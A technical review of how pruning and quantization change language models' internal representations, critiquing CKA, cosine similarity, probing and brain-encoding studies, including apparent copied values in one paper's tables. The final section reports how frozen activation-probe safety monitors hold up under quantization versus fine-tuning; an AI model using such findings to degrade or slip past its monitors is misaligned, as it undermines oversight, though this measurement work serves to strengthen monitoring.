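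Davari and colleagues then retrained the classifier to produce whatever CKA scores they chose. Its accuracy was 85.9% at first, 85.5% after they maximized the similarity between all its layers, and 85.4% after they minimized it. They also produced layer-by-layer similarity maps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a carrot, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Compression isn't designed to change CKA scores, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. They recommend using several measures together. In *Do Coresets, Pruning, and Quantization Preserve Neural Network Representations?*, Shinde and Sharma (2026) combined four measures into a score called REPS. It had a correlation of 0.988 with losses of accuracy under compression, but they tested it only on a small image classifier.

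### Hidden states, scores and probabilities under pruning

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, use cosine similarity to explain why pruned models often keep their multiple-choice scores but can no longer write a correct answer. Their main experiments remove whole attention or feed-forward steps, which is much cruder than zeroing individual weights. These are their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct and, in the retrieval column, for E5-Mistral, a search model of the same design:

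| | Parameters | Multiple choice | Generation | GSM8K alone | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 7.1 billion | 69.3 | 22.3 | 48.4 | 58.3 |
| 8 attention steps removed | 6.8 billion | 69.8 | 13.4 | 36.2 | 53.5 |
| 8 feed-forward steps removed | 5.7 billion | 64.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

The averages in the table are calculated from the paper's scores for individual tasks. A few differ slightly from the paper's own averages, including those for generation (13.4 here, 13.2 in the paper) and retrieval (58.3 here, 58.9 in the paper).

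To find where the damage arises, He and colleagues pruned one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct at a time and compared the results in three forms:

1. the hidden state h
2. the raw token scores (logits) z that the output matrix gives for h
3. the probabilities p

The hidden states of the original and pruned models had high cosine similarity, except at the first and last layers. Similarity was even higher for the raw scores, but for the probabilities it varied widely and was often much lower. Pruning with Wanda gave a similar pattern.

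For small changes, they derive

1 − cos(h, h + Δh) ≈ ‖Δh⊥‖² / (2‖h‖²)

1 − cos(p, p + Δp) ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²)

In the top formula, Δh⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to h. For a given Δh⊥, similarity falls less when h is longer. In the bottom formula, T is the softmax temperature, usually 1, and the variance gives the most weight to the most likely tokens. This formula doesn't divide by the size of z, so a change that is small relative to z can still shift a lot of probability between tokens.

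This is correct, but part of the contrast comes from using cosine similarity on raw scores. Suppose pruning changes two tokens' scores from 20 and 19 to 19 and 20. Cosine similarity is 0.999 for the scores but only 0.65 for the probabilities, which change from 73% and 27% to 27% and 73%. If we subtract 19.5 from all four scores, they become 0.5 and −0.5 before pruning and −0.5 and 0.5 after it. Softmax still gives the same probabilities, but the cosine similarity between the scores is now −1. The 0.999 came almost entirely from a shared offset that has no effect on the output, so the impression that the scores barely changed and softmax amplified the difference is partly an artifact of the measure.

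The explanation for multiple choice doesn't depend on that comparison. A multiple-choice test uses only the scores of a few options, such as A to D, at a single step. If pruning lowers all four scores by 2, the model may become much less likely to produce any of them, but the same option still has the highest score. In the prompts He and colleagues examined, the options were mostly not among the model's most probable tokens, and their order usually stayed the same even when the top of the distribution changed a lot.

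Generation uses the most probable tokens at every step, and each chosen token becomes part of the next step's input. With eight attention steps removed, similarity in all three forms was much higher at the first generated token than at later ones. That comparison used one arithmetic question, so it illustrates the mechanism but not how common it is. AWQ's similarity stayed higher than with either Wanda at 50% sparsity or the removal of attention steps.

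He and colleagues count retrieval among the robust tasks, but removing the attention steps cost E5-Mistral about 8% of its score.

### Scale, shape and head

Researchers often want to know which of several compressed copies is worst and what went wrong in it. CKA works fairly well for identifying the worst copy when the copies differ a lot. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), CKA stayed high until magnitude pruning had removed about 40% of the weights in a single transformer layer, and then it fell.

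Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, address the second question by separating three sources of change. They compare only the last hidden state, just before the output matrix, which they call the head. If ρ is the typical length of these hidden states in the original model and ρ′ in the compressed one, the average squared distance between the two sets is exactly

(ρ − ρ′)² + 2ρρ′(1 − Ω)

This is the law of cosines applied to a whole set of vectors. Ω is a cosine similarity over all the tokens together, in which longer vectors count for more. The left term is the change in scale, and the right term is the change in shape. The full result limits how much the model's average loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) can change:

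change in loss ≤ K √( (ρ − ρ′)² + 2ρρ′(1 − Ω) ) + head term

K is the largest distance between any two tokens' vectors in the output matrix. The head term measures how much the two output matrices differ on the hidden states that occur in the data, and it is zero if compression does not change the output matrix.

Lin and Sun report these figures for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU:

| Version | Ω | Hidden-state term | Head term | Limit on change in loss | Actual change in loss |
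|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.9999 | 6.1 | 0 | 6.1 | 0.0017 |
| GGUF, 8-bit | 0.9989 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 0.0002 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 0.9765 | 79.2 | 18.9 | 98.1 | 0.0356 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 0.7751 | 248.2 | 19.6 | 267.7 | 0.3658 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.9299 | 136.7 | 0 | 136.7 | 0.1422 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 0.9125 | 155.4 | 0 | 155.4 | 0.0750 |
| FP4, 4-bit | 0.9197 | 145.1 | 0 | 145.1 | 0.1306 |

The limit holds in every case but is far too loose to estimate the damage. One limit is 98, but a model that gave every token in Llama's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of only about 11.8. Lin and Sun use the limit only to rank versions. Across two models and five benchmarks, PRISM's average rank correlation with the actual change in loss was 0.875 and CKA's was 0.899, so PRISM ranks versions no better than CKA. Much of this success must come from telling 2-bit versions from 8-bit ones.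 Among the 4-bit versions in the table, NF4 has a smaller change in loss than GPTQ or FP4, even though it has the lowest Ω.

PRISM also needs less data than measuring the change in loss directly. With eight text sequences per benchmark, a version of the limit that first aligns the hidden states by rotation had a correlation of 0.932 with the ranking from all 512 sequences. On the same eight sequences, the correlation was 0.903 for CKA and 0.795 for the change in loss. This advantage disappears with all 512 sequences, because the same run of the model gives the change in loss directly.

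The split into scale, shape and head terms is more useful. At 2 bits, the scale term is about 24 and the shape term about 9,000, so almost all the change is in the directions of the hidden states. In a 6-bit GGUF version of Qwen3-8B, tested on a reading-comprehension benchmark, the hidden states were almost intact (Ω was 0.9997) and the head term made up three-quarters of the limit. This suggests giving the output matrix more bits, though Lin and Sun didn't test whether that helps.

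### Does restoring similarity restore ability?

If the loss of similarity causes the loss of ability, then training a compressed model to regain the similarity should bring the ability back. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Matching*, tested this on models quantized to 4 bits in the NVFP4 format. Unlike the other compressed models here, these had further training. One version learned only to match the original's output probabilities, by minimizing KL divergence. Another had a second goal, of equal weight, which was to keep CKA high at every layer. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the results were:

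| Version | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Average CKA | CKA, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 79.6% | 63.2% | 62.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NVFP4, no training | 62.9% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained on outputs | 68.5% | 59.5% | 57.9% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Trained on outputs and CKA | 72.3% | 61.1% | 59.8% | 0.99 | 0.97 |

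Quantization alone lowered the model's AIME score by 16.7 points, while average CKA still rounded to 1.00. Training on outputs then raised all three benchmark scores and lowered CKA. In a larger model, Nemotron 3 Nano, the same training lowered last-layer CKA from 0.983 to 0.740 but raised AIME from 85.0% to 87.9%. In both models, the 4-bit version without this training has a higher CKA than the version with it, and its benchmark scores are lower or equal. This conflicts with Tu and colleagues' statement that lower CKA goes with worse reasoning and coding.

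Adding CKA to the training raised Qwen's scores by 1.6 to 3.8 points but Nemotron's by only 0 to 1.4, so similarity may be useful as a training goal even though it is a poor measure of damage. AIME has 30 problems, so 3.8 points is about one problem, although the score is averaged over 16 attempts at each. Tu and colleagues didn't compare CKA with another way of keeping hidden states close to the original's, so it isn't clear that CKA itself was responsible for the gains. With average CKA back at 0.99, Qwen still scored 7.3 points below the original on AIME.

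Yang and colleagues show that similarity can work badly as the only training goal. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student only to match the 4-billion-parameter teacher's hidden states. The student's MATH-500 score rose from 25% to 46% in ten steps and then fell to 11%, while the similarity kept rising, from 0.97 to 0.98. Leaving the massive dimensions out of the training goal made the final score worse. The same approach raised the student's score from 83.7% to 87.2% when student and teacher had the same architecture and a common origin, which is closer to the case of a compressed model and its original.

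### Reading a high or a low score

A high CKA is good evidence that the directions with the most variance have kept their arrangement. It doesn't show that the model has kept its abilities, or that a property carried by low-variance directions has survived. The evidence is a little stronger if researchers leave out the first token and the massive dimensions and report each layer separately.

Similarity scores also need a baseline, because a score of 0.98 is hard to interpret without one. In Lin and Sun's table, the FP16 version can serve as the baseline because it should be almost identical to the original. Its hidden-state term is 6.1. The term is about 3 times as large for the 8-bit version and 13 times as large for the 4-bit GGUF version. This difference is easy to miss when comparing similarity scores of 0.9989 and 0.9765.

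A low CKA shows that the arrangement of the tokens has changed, though a few extreme tokens may account for most of the change. It doesn't show that the model has got worse, since Tu and colleagues' training lowered CKA but improved the answers. If cosine similarity is low but CKA is close to 1, the hidden states have probably rotated or reflected together. Re-encoding all the documents with the compressed model would then repair a search index built with the original model's vectors.

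## Linguistic probes and brain recordings for four compression methods

CKA can show that a compressed model arranges its tokens much as the original does, but not whether it still represents a particular property, such as which noun a pronoun refers to. A probe can test one such property at a time. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) probed open models compressed with AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant. They also measured how well the models' hidden states predict brain activity in people listening to stories, and included unstructured magnitude pruning in that test. They conclude that compression harms the linguistic information a probe can read but mostly leaves brain prediction intact, except under GPTQ. The evidence for harm to linguistic information is much weaker than the evidence on brain prediction, because the probe tables contain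 what look like copying errors.

### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state h and turns it into a probability:

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training a probe takes three steps:

1. Run labelled sentences through the language model and record the hidden states.
2. Choose w and b so that p is high for the "yes" examples and low for the "no" examples. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
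3. Score the probe on sentences that were not in its training data.

Oota and colleagues trained new probes for every compressed model instead of reusing those trained on the full-precision model. A new probe can still detect a property that compression has only encoded differently, so a lower score suggests that the property has become harder to decode in any direction.

The probing tasks come from FlashHolmes, a shortened version of a 2024 benchmark called Holmes. It has 208 datasets in five fields: 19 on morphology (such as irregular word forms), 75 on syntax, 67 on semantics, 28 on discourse, and 19 on reasoning, which here mostly means handling negation. The paper's tables list scores for 14 tasks.

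One of the discourse tasks is bridging. In "She bought a bicycle, but a pedal was loose", the reader has to infer that the pedal belongs to the bicycle. A bridging probe tests whether the hidden states contain that kind of link between phrases.

Oota and colleagues give a single number per task with no measure of spread, so it's hard to tell whether a small loss is due to chance. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), which uses FlashHolmes to compare model designs, averages its scores over five runs with different random seeds.

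### Predicting brain scans from hidden states

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Oota and colleagues used public recordings of nine people listening to eleven stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme. Ten stories, with 3,737 scans, served for training, and the eleventh, with 291 scans, for testing. The procedure was:

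1. Run each word through the model with up to 20 words of context, and record its hidden state at every layer.
2. Combine the hidden states into one vector per scan. The scanner took one scan every two seconds, which is about six words.
3. Join the vectors from four successive delays, covering about eight seconds, because blood flow responds slowly.
4. For each voxel, fit a set of weights that predicts its response from the joined vector.
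5. Predict the responses to the test story and correlate the predictions with the real scans.

Step 4 uses ridge regression. If x_t is the joined vector for scan t and y_t is the voxel's response, it finds the weights b that minimize

Σ_t (y_t − x_t · b)² + λ‖b‖²

Each hidden state in Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers, so each voxel needs 8,192 weights, more than twice the number of training scans. The λ term penalizes large weights. Without it, the regression could fit the training stories perfectly and still predict new ones badly. The researchers chose λ using a tenth of the training data.

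Brain scans are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't predict them exactly. Oota and colleagues therefore divide the model's correlation at each voxel by an estimate of how well other listeners' responses predict that voxel. If the model's correlation is 0.27 and the estimate is 0.30, the normalized alignment is 0.90. The final score is the average over voxels where the estimate is at least 0.05. Scores can exceed 1. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, scores 1.009 in the angular gyrus, a region involved in processing meaning.

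They fit a separate regression for every layer and report only the best one, so damage elsewhere in the model may not show up in the score. Quantization shifted the position of the best layer by at most two layers.

### Small changes in brain alignment

These are the normalized alignments for two sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.924 | 0.830 |
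| AWQ | 0.933 | 0.854 |
| SmoothQuant | 0.930 | 0.836 |
| GPTQ | 0.910 | 0.828 |
| Magnitude pruning, 10% | 0.910 | 0.847 |
| Magnitude pruning, 25% | 0.908 | 0.824 |
| Magnitude pruning, 50% | 0.907 | 0.608 |

The standard errors for the 3B model are 0.03 to 0.04, larger than any difference in its column. Most of that spread comes from differences between people, though, and a paired test removes it by comparing two scores from the same person. Its test statistic is

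t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

where n is the number of people. For Qwen2.5-3B, none of the three quantized versions differs significantly from full precision. GPTQ comes closest, with a loss of 0.014 (t = 2.24, p ≈ 0.08). It also scores 0.024 below AWQ and 0.020 below SmoothQuant, both with p below 0.05. Those two results are weak, because the paper makes six comparisons for each model, and the usual correction for that would require p to be below about 0.008.

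Switching from the full-precision 3B model to the 1.5B one costs 0.073 in the paper's paired comparison (p = 0.004), five times GPTQ's loss.

The evidence against GPTQ is stronger across several models. These are the changes from full precision:

| Model | AWQ | SmoothQuant | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.024 | +0.004 | −0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.010 | +0.007 | −0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.020 | +0.005 | −0.020 |
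| LLaMA-3.2-1B | −0.035 | −0.002 | −0.076 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | −0.047 | −0.036 | −0.059 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | +0.010 | −0.005 | −0.020 |

GPTQ has the lowest score in all six rows. If the three methods were equally good and the rows were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 729. The rows aren't independent, since they use the same listeners and stories, but the pattern still suggests that GPTQ is slightly worse on this test. The description of the methods doesn't specify the calibration text, so we can't tell whether GPTQ would do better if calibrated on spoken stories.

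The claim that AWQ and SmoothQuant preserve alignment is less well supported. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, AWQ reduced alignment by 0.047, more than three times the reduction from GPTQ on Qwen2.5-3B. Oota and colleagues report no significant difference (p ≈ 0.12), but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 0.02 to a loss of about 0.11, which is too wide to show that AWQ preserved alignment.

The paper also treats pruning inconsistently. The abstract reports general robustness to compression, including most pruning, with GPTQ as the exception. But in Qwen2.5-3B, every level of pruning scores the same as GPTQ or lower. GPTQ and 10% pruning both score 0.910, so they should both count as preserving the representations if either does.

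Light pruning also gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance. Removing the smallest 10% of weights should barely affect a model, but it lowered the 3B model's alignment by 0.014 and raised the 1.5B model's by 0.017. Removing 50% lowered the 3B model's alignment by only another 0.003. A change of 0.014 in a single model, after either pruning or GPTQ, could therefore easily be noise.

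Severe damage does lower brain alignment. At 50% sparsity, the 1.5B model's alignment fell from 0.830 to 0.608. The 3B model's alignment stayed at 0.907 at the same sparsity, which is surprising given that this kind of pruning tripled Llama-2-7B's perplexity. Oota and colleagues don't report perplexity for the pruned models, so we can't tell whether Qwen2.5-3B still worked normally or had lost abilities that brain alignment doesn't detect.

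### Nine listeners or six

The paper says that its paired tests cover nine people, but its figures match a sample of six. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. For the 1.5B model at its best layer, the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.0892 and a standard error of 0.0364, and their ratio is 2.45, the square root of 6. A t of 3.16 gives the reported p = 0.025 with six people, but 0.013 with nine. The brain maps for Qwen2.5 also show six participants. The smaller sample doesn't reverse any result for Qwen2.5-3B, but tests on six people could easily miss a real loss.

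The results for LLaMA-3-8B have a more serious problem. Three of its six t values are infinite, and the others are in the hundreds of trillions. By the formula above, t is infinite only if the difference is identical for every person, so AWQ would have to raise everyone's alignment by exactly 0.010 and GPTQ lower it by exactly 0.020. That would happen if the scores were calculated by adding a constant to the full-precision results, but not with real brain measurements. The paper presents these differences as highly significant, but they shouldn't count as evidence until someone explains them. GPTQ is still lowest in the other five rows.

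### The same probe scores in different columns

The most striking number in the probe results is for bridging. On one version of the task, Qwen2.5-3B scores 0.798 at full precision, 0.794 with AWQ and 0.433 with GPTQ. If that were right, GPTQ would have made a whole type of discourse information almost unreadable while AWQ left it alone. The rest of the table makes it hard to believe. The last two columns here come from other models:

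| Task | Qwen 3B, full | Qwen 3B, AWQ | Qwen 3B, GPTQ | Qwen 1.5B, SmoothQuant | LLaMA 3B, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging (edge) | 0.798 | 0.794 | 0.433 | 0.799 | 0.433 |
| Bridging (sentence) | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.410 | 0.800 | 0.410 |
| Coreference | 0.352 | 0.433 | 0.410 | 0.399 | 0.410 |
| Constituent depth | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.845 |
| Constituent length | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.895 |
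| Negation span | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.743 | 0.814 |
| Negation correspondence | 0.689 | 0.687 | 0.685 | 0.603 | 0.697 |
| Negated antonyms | 0.701 | 0.699 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.706 |
| Object animacy | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Object gender | 0.482 | 0.402 | 0.531 | 0.535 | 0.639 |
| Object number | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.717 |
| Adjunct island | 0.678 | 0.677 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.741 |
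| Pronoun gender agreement | 0.622 | 0.619 | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0.736 |
| Pronoun number agreement | 0.647 | 0.661 | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.669 |

Seven of the 14 GPTQ scores for the 3B model match the SmoothQuant scores for the 1.5B model to three decimals. Even one or two exact matches would be unusual between different models compressed by different methods. The three discourse scores also match the GPTQ scores for LLaMA-3.2-3B, which comes from another company and has a different architecture.

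The low bridging scores look like coreference scores. Scores for coreference, the task of judging whether two phrases refer to the same thing, are between 0.352 and 0.433 in every version of the four smaller models. The AWQ coreference score for both 3B models is also 0.433. The simplest explanation is that someone copied coreference results into the bridging rows and filled much of the remaining GPTQ column from the 1.5B model. The paper has a similar mix-up in an experiment on reconstructing the stories from brain scans. The text gives the 1B LLaMA model a word-overlap score of 0.070, but the table gives that score to the 8B model and 0.111 to the 1B model.

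The scores on the three negation tasks are too regular to be plausible. In both 3B models, AWQ lowers each score by exactly 0.002 and SmoothQuant by exactly 0.001, while GPTQ lowers the three scores by 0.004, 0.004 and 0.003, in the same task order. Separately trained probes on two unrelated models are unlikely to produce that pattern. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, AWQ and SmoothQuant have identical scores on ten of the 14 tasks, including the same loss of 0.061 on two syntax tasks, even though one method probably stored weights at 4 bits and the other at 8.

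Even the full-precision bridging scores may not measure bridging. On one variant of the task, all four versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and all four of LLaMA-3.2-1B score exactly 0.800. If four-fifths of the test examples have the same label, a probe that always predicts that label would score 0.800 whatever the hidden states contain. Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B both score 0.667 on this task, well below the smaller models, which would also be odd if the probe were detecting real knowledge of discourse. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of always predicting one label, so this is only a suspicion.

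The tables provide little support for the abstract's claim that compression degrades "discourse, syntax, and morphology". The discourse loss depends on the doubtful bridging values. Qwen2.5-3B's syntax losses under GPTQ all come from the values that match the 1.5B model's, and LLaMA-3.2-3B loses at most 0.003 on the same three tasks. On the two morphology tasks, constituent depth and length, GPTQ raises Qwen2.5-3B's scores and leaves LLaMA-3.2-3B's almost unchanged.

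The published version seems to have the same problems. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted *Linguistic Properties and Model Scale in Brain Encoding* for 2026, and the conference abstract repeats the same claims. The conference slides by Oota and colleagues also repeat them, give the number of participants as nine and contain no corrected table. Only the probes' raw outputs could show which scores are right.

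### File sizes and bits

GPTQ might look worse simply because it compressed the model more. The paper lists Qwen2.5-3B at 6.1 GB in full precision, 2.69 GB with AWQ and 2.10 GB with GPTQ. The other small models show a similar gap, but the two 7B files are almost the same size.

The gap in file size probably arises because the AWQ file stores two copies of one matrix and the GPTQ file stores one. The 3B model uses this matrix both to look up token vectors and to score the next token. According to Qwen, the model has 3.09 billion weights, of which 2.77 billion lie outside the matrix. The matrix therefore has about 0.32 billion weights, and one 16-bit copy takes 0.64 GB. The other weights take about 1.44 GB at 4 bits, including their scales. The total is about 2.1 GB with one copy of the matrix and 2.7 GB with two, close to the sizes of the GPTQ and AWQ files respectively. Qwen's own 4-bit releases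 differ in the same way. A GPTQ file for a 3B chat model is 2.07 GB, and an AWQ file for a 3B coding model is 2.7 GB. So AWQ and GPTQ probably used the same number of bits here, and file size doesn't explain the difference in alignment.

SmoothQuant's 3B model file is 4.02 GB, as expected for 8-bit weights and two 16-bit copies of the shared matrix. One table in the paper labels SmoothQuant as 4-bit, but the file sizes for both the 1.5B and 3B models fit 8 bits. SmoothQuant therefore achieves its good alignment with twice as many bits per weight as AWQ or GPTQ, although it also has to round the activations.

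### Whether probes and brain alignment come apart

Oota and colleagues interpret their results as a dissociation, in which compression can remove linguistic information without much effect on brain prediction. But they also report that AWQ and SmoothQuant largely preserve both measures, while GPTQ lowers both. Since both measures fall under GPTQ, the dissociation depends on the difference in size between its 46% drop on the bridging probe and its 1.5% drop in brain alignment, and the 46% figure comes from the doubtful column.

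The paper also reports that task scores and brain alignment diverge between models of different sizes, a finding that depends less on that column. The 14 listed tasks average 0.705 for the full-precision Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.702 for the 3B model, yet the smaller model has clearly lower brain alignment. This suggests that the two measure different things, though it isn't a result about compression.

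There are good reasons why a loss of linguistic information might not affect brain alignment. Each scan covers about six words, so a distinction that depends on one word gets mixed with its neighbours. Ridge regression also pays little attention to directions in which the vectors vary little. If d² is the sum of squares along one principal direction of the training data, ridge keeps this share of the weight that ordinary regression would give it:

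d² / (d² + λ)

With λ at 1,000, a direction with d² of 100,000 keeps 99% of its weight, and one with d² of 100 keeps 9%. Compression could erase the second direction with little effect on the predictions, even if a probe needed it. CKA has a similar weakness. Oota and colleagues first rescale every channel to the same variance, so a few channels with huge values can't dominate as they can in CKA. But combinations of channels can still differ greatly in variance.

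Other work finds a closer link between brain alignment and linguistic ability. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) deliberately trained language models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their language modelling performance high. They report that this substantially impaired the models' performance in tests on over 200 tasks. This result could be compatible with a dissociation under compression, since removing what predicts brain activity may harm linguistic ability even if some linguistic losses don't affect brain prediction. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) links a difference between the two halves of the brain to the growth of formal linguistic competence (mainly grammar). A whole-brain average, like the one in the tables above, could miss a change in that difference.

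These results don't show whether ordinary benchmarks would have missed the damage, because Oota and colleagues report no perplexity, MMLU or similar scores for any of their compressed models. The "task performance" that the abstract contrasts with brain prediction is performance on the FlashHolmes probes. The compressed models may have kept their benchmark scores, as the 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ copies of Llama-3.1-8B discussed earlier stayed within half a point of the original on MMLU, but smaller models usually lose more at 4 bits. To show hidden damage, a study would need to run both benchmarks and probes on the same compressed files.

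### Readable, used and guessed

Even correct probe scores would need careful interpretation, because a probe shows only that a classifier can detect a property, not that the model uses it. In the earlier example of the hidden state (3, 1), compression reversed the probe's output without changing the next token. A probe's score can also stay high while the model makes grammatical mistakes, if the direction that records whether a subject is plural survives but compression damages the later layer that uses it to choose between "is" and "are". And a linear probe may miss information that is still present in a form no weighted sum can recover.

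A probe can also succeed by memorizing labels instead of using information in the hidden states. Researchers check for this with a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They replace the real labels with random ones, for example by assigning each word an arbitrary category, and train the same kind of probe on them. The hidden states don't contain these categories, so a high control score shows that the probe can memorize. A score of 0.80 on the real task is convincing if the control score is 0.50, but much less so if it is 0.78. For a compressed model, it is useful to compare the gap between the two scores with the same gap in the original model. The tables from Oota and colleagues include no control scores.

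In the earlier *Probing the Pitfalls*, Pletenev (2024) used control tasks to study factorization, a compression method that replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. Pletenev factorized the feed-forward layers of BERT and Llama-2-7B, then trained probes and control probes with three random seeds each. In BERT, the probes for sentiment and grammatical acceptability mostly beat their controls by more than 0.2 on the F-score, which combines precision and recall. A probe that separated true answers from false ones fell to about 0.5 at the strongest compression, which Pletenev interprets as a complete loss.

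When the simplest factorization compressed all the feed-forward layers equally, probes recovered less syntactic and semantic information from the model, and its benchmark scores also fell. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU dropped from 45.6% to 29.6% at a compression rate of 5%, and to 25.7% at 15%, which is about what guessing would give. Weighting the factorization by each parameter's importance raised the score at 5% to only 33.7%, so in that study the MMLU score alone was reason enough to reject the compressed model.

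## Reusing probes trained on the uncompressed model

Oota and colleagues retrained a probe on each compressed model, which tests whether a property can still be read from some direction in the model's representations. A frozen probe is trained on the full-precision model and applied unchanged to the compressed one, so it tests whether the property can still be read from the same direction as before compression. A safety monitor built on a 16-bit model and then run on a 4-bit copy is a frozen probe.

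### Rotation and shift

Suppose hidden states have two numbers. The "yes" examples centre on (1, 0) and the "no" examples on (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The probe's score is simply the first number, and it answers "yes" if the score is above zero. If compression rotates all the hidden states by an angle θ, the centre of the "yes" class moves to (cos θ, sin θ), so its score falls from 1 to cos θ:

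| Rotation | Centre of "yes" class | Its score, frozen probe | Accuracy, frozen probe | Accuracy, retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 15° | (0.97, 0.26) | 0.97 | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 0 | 50% | 97.7% |

The margin here is the distance from a class centre's score to the threshold. Small rotations of the data barely reduce a frozen probe's margin, but a 60° rotation halves it and a 90° rotation reduces it to zero. A retrained probe keeps its full margin because its direction rotates with the data.

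Real probes can tolerate fairly large rotations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them to versions that developers had trained further. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. AUC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random safe one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In the four versions trained on another model's reasoning, the original probes kept 88–98% of the class separation that a retrained probe found, compared with the 82–86% expected from the angles alone. Some of the rotation was probably in directions the probes don't use. Because the later versions were trained further rather than compressed, these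 results don't show how quantization affects probes.

Hidden states can also shift without rotating. If compression adds 1 to the first number of every hidden state in the example, the class centres score 2 and 0. Half the "no" examples are now above the threshold, and accuracy falls to 75%. AUC stays the same because every score has risen by the same amount. In simulations from *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026), a large shift lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 55.0% but left AUC at 0.804, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. Weakening the signal instead lowered AUC, and a new threshold recovered only 17–37%. A test of a frozen monitor therefore needs to measure accuracy at the old threshold as well as AUC.

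### Numerical noise in probe scores

The rounding differences that can change a model's answers without any quantization also change probe scores a little, and they vary with the hardware and the batch size (the number of texts processed at once). Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this with 768 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. They included logistic regressions and small neural networks, and read hidden states from four layers, at the end of the prompt and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

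Khatri trained each probe at one batch size and in one number format, then tested it at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in three formats: 32-bit numbers and two kinds of 16-bit numbers, float16 and bfloat16. At the end of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 points in 1,392 comparisons, and the average change was 0.04 points. For probes that read the last layer, Khatri also counted individual verdicts that changed between two runs:

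| Position | All texts | Same generated tokens in both runs | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Most of the changed verdicts come from changed text. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. The model then continues with different words, so the probe receives a different input. With bfloat16, changing only the batch size made 25% of texts differ by the 20th token. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size didn't change any verdicts in 201,960 evaluations.

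These figures give a noise floor for claims about quantization. If both models read the same prompt, an accuracy change of more than about half a point, or a change in more than about one verdict in a thousand, exceeds this numerical noise. If each model writes its own text, a change in 3% of verdicts could be noise. The floor is approximate because both tasks are fairly easy and Khatri trained each probe only once, so we don't know how much accuracy would vary with the random seed.

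### Frozen probes on GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 models

Very few studies have applied frozen probes to GPTQ or AWQ models. The most direct test is by Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, who trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan tested them unchanged on quantized and fine-tuned copies, using six layers and five probes per layer:

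| Change to the model | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 weights | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8, SmoothQuant-style | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

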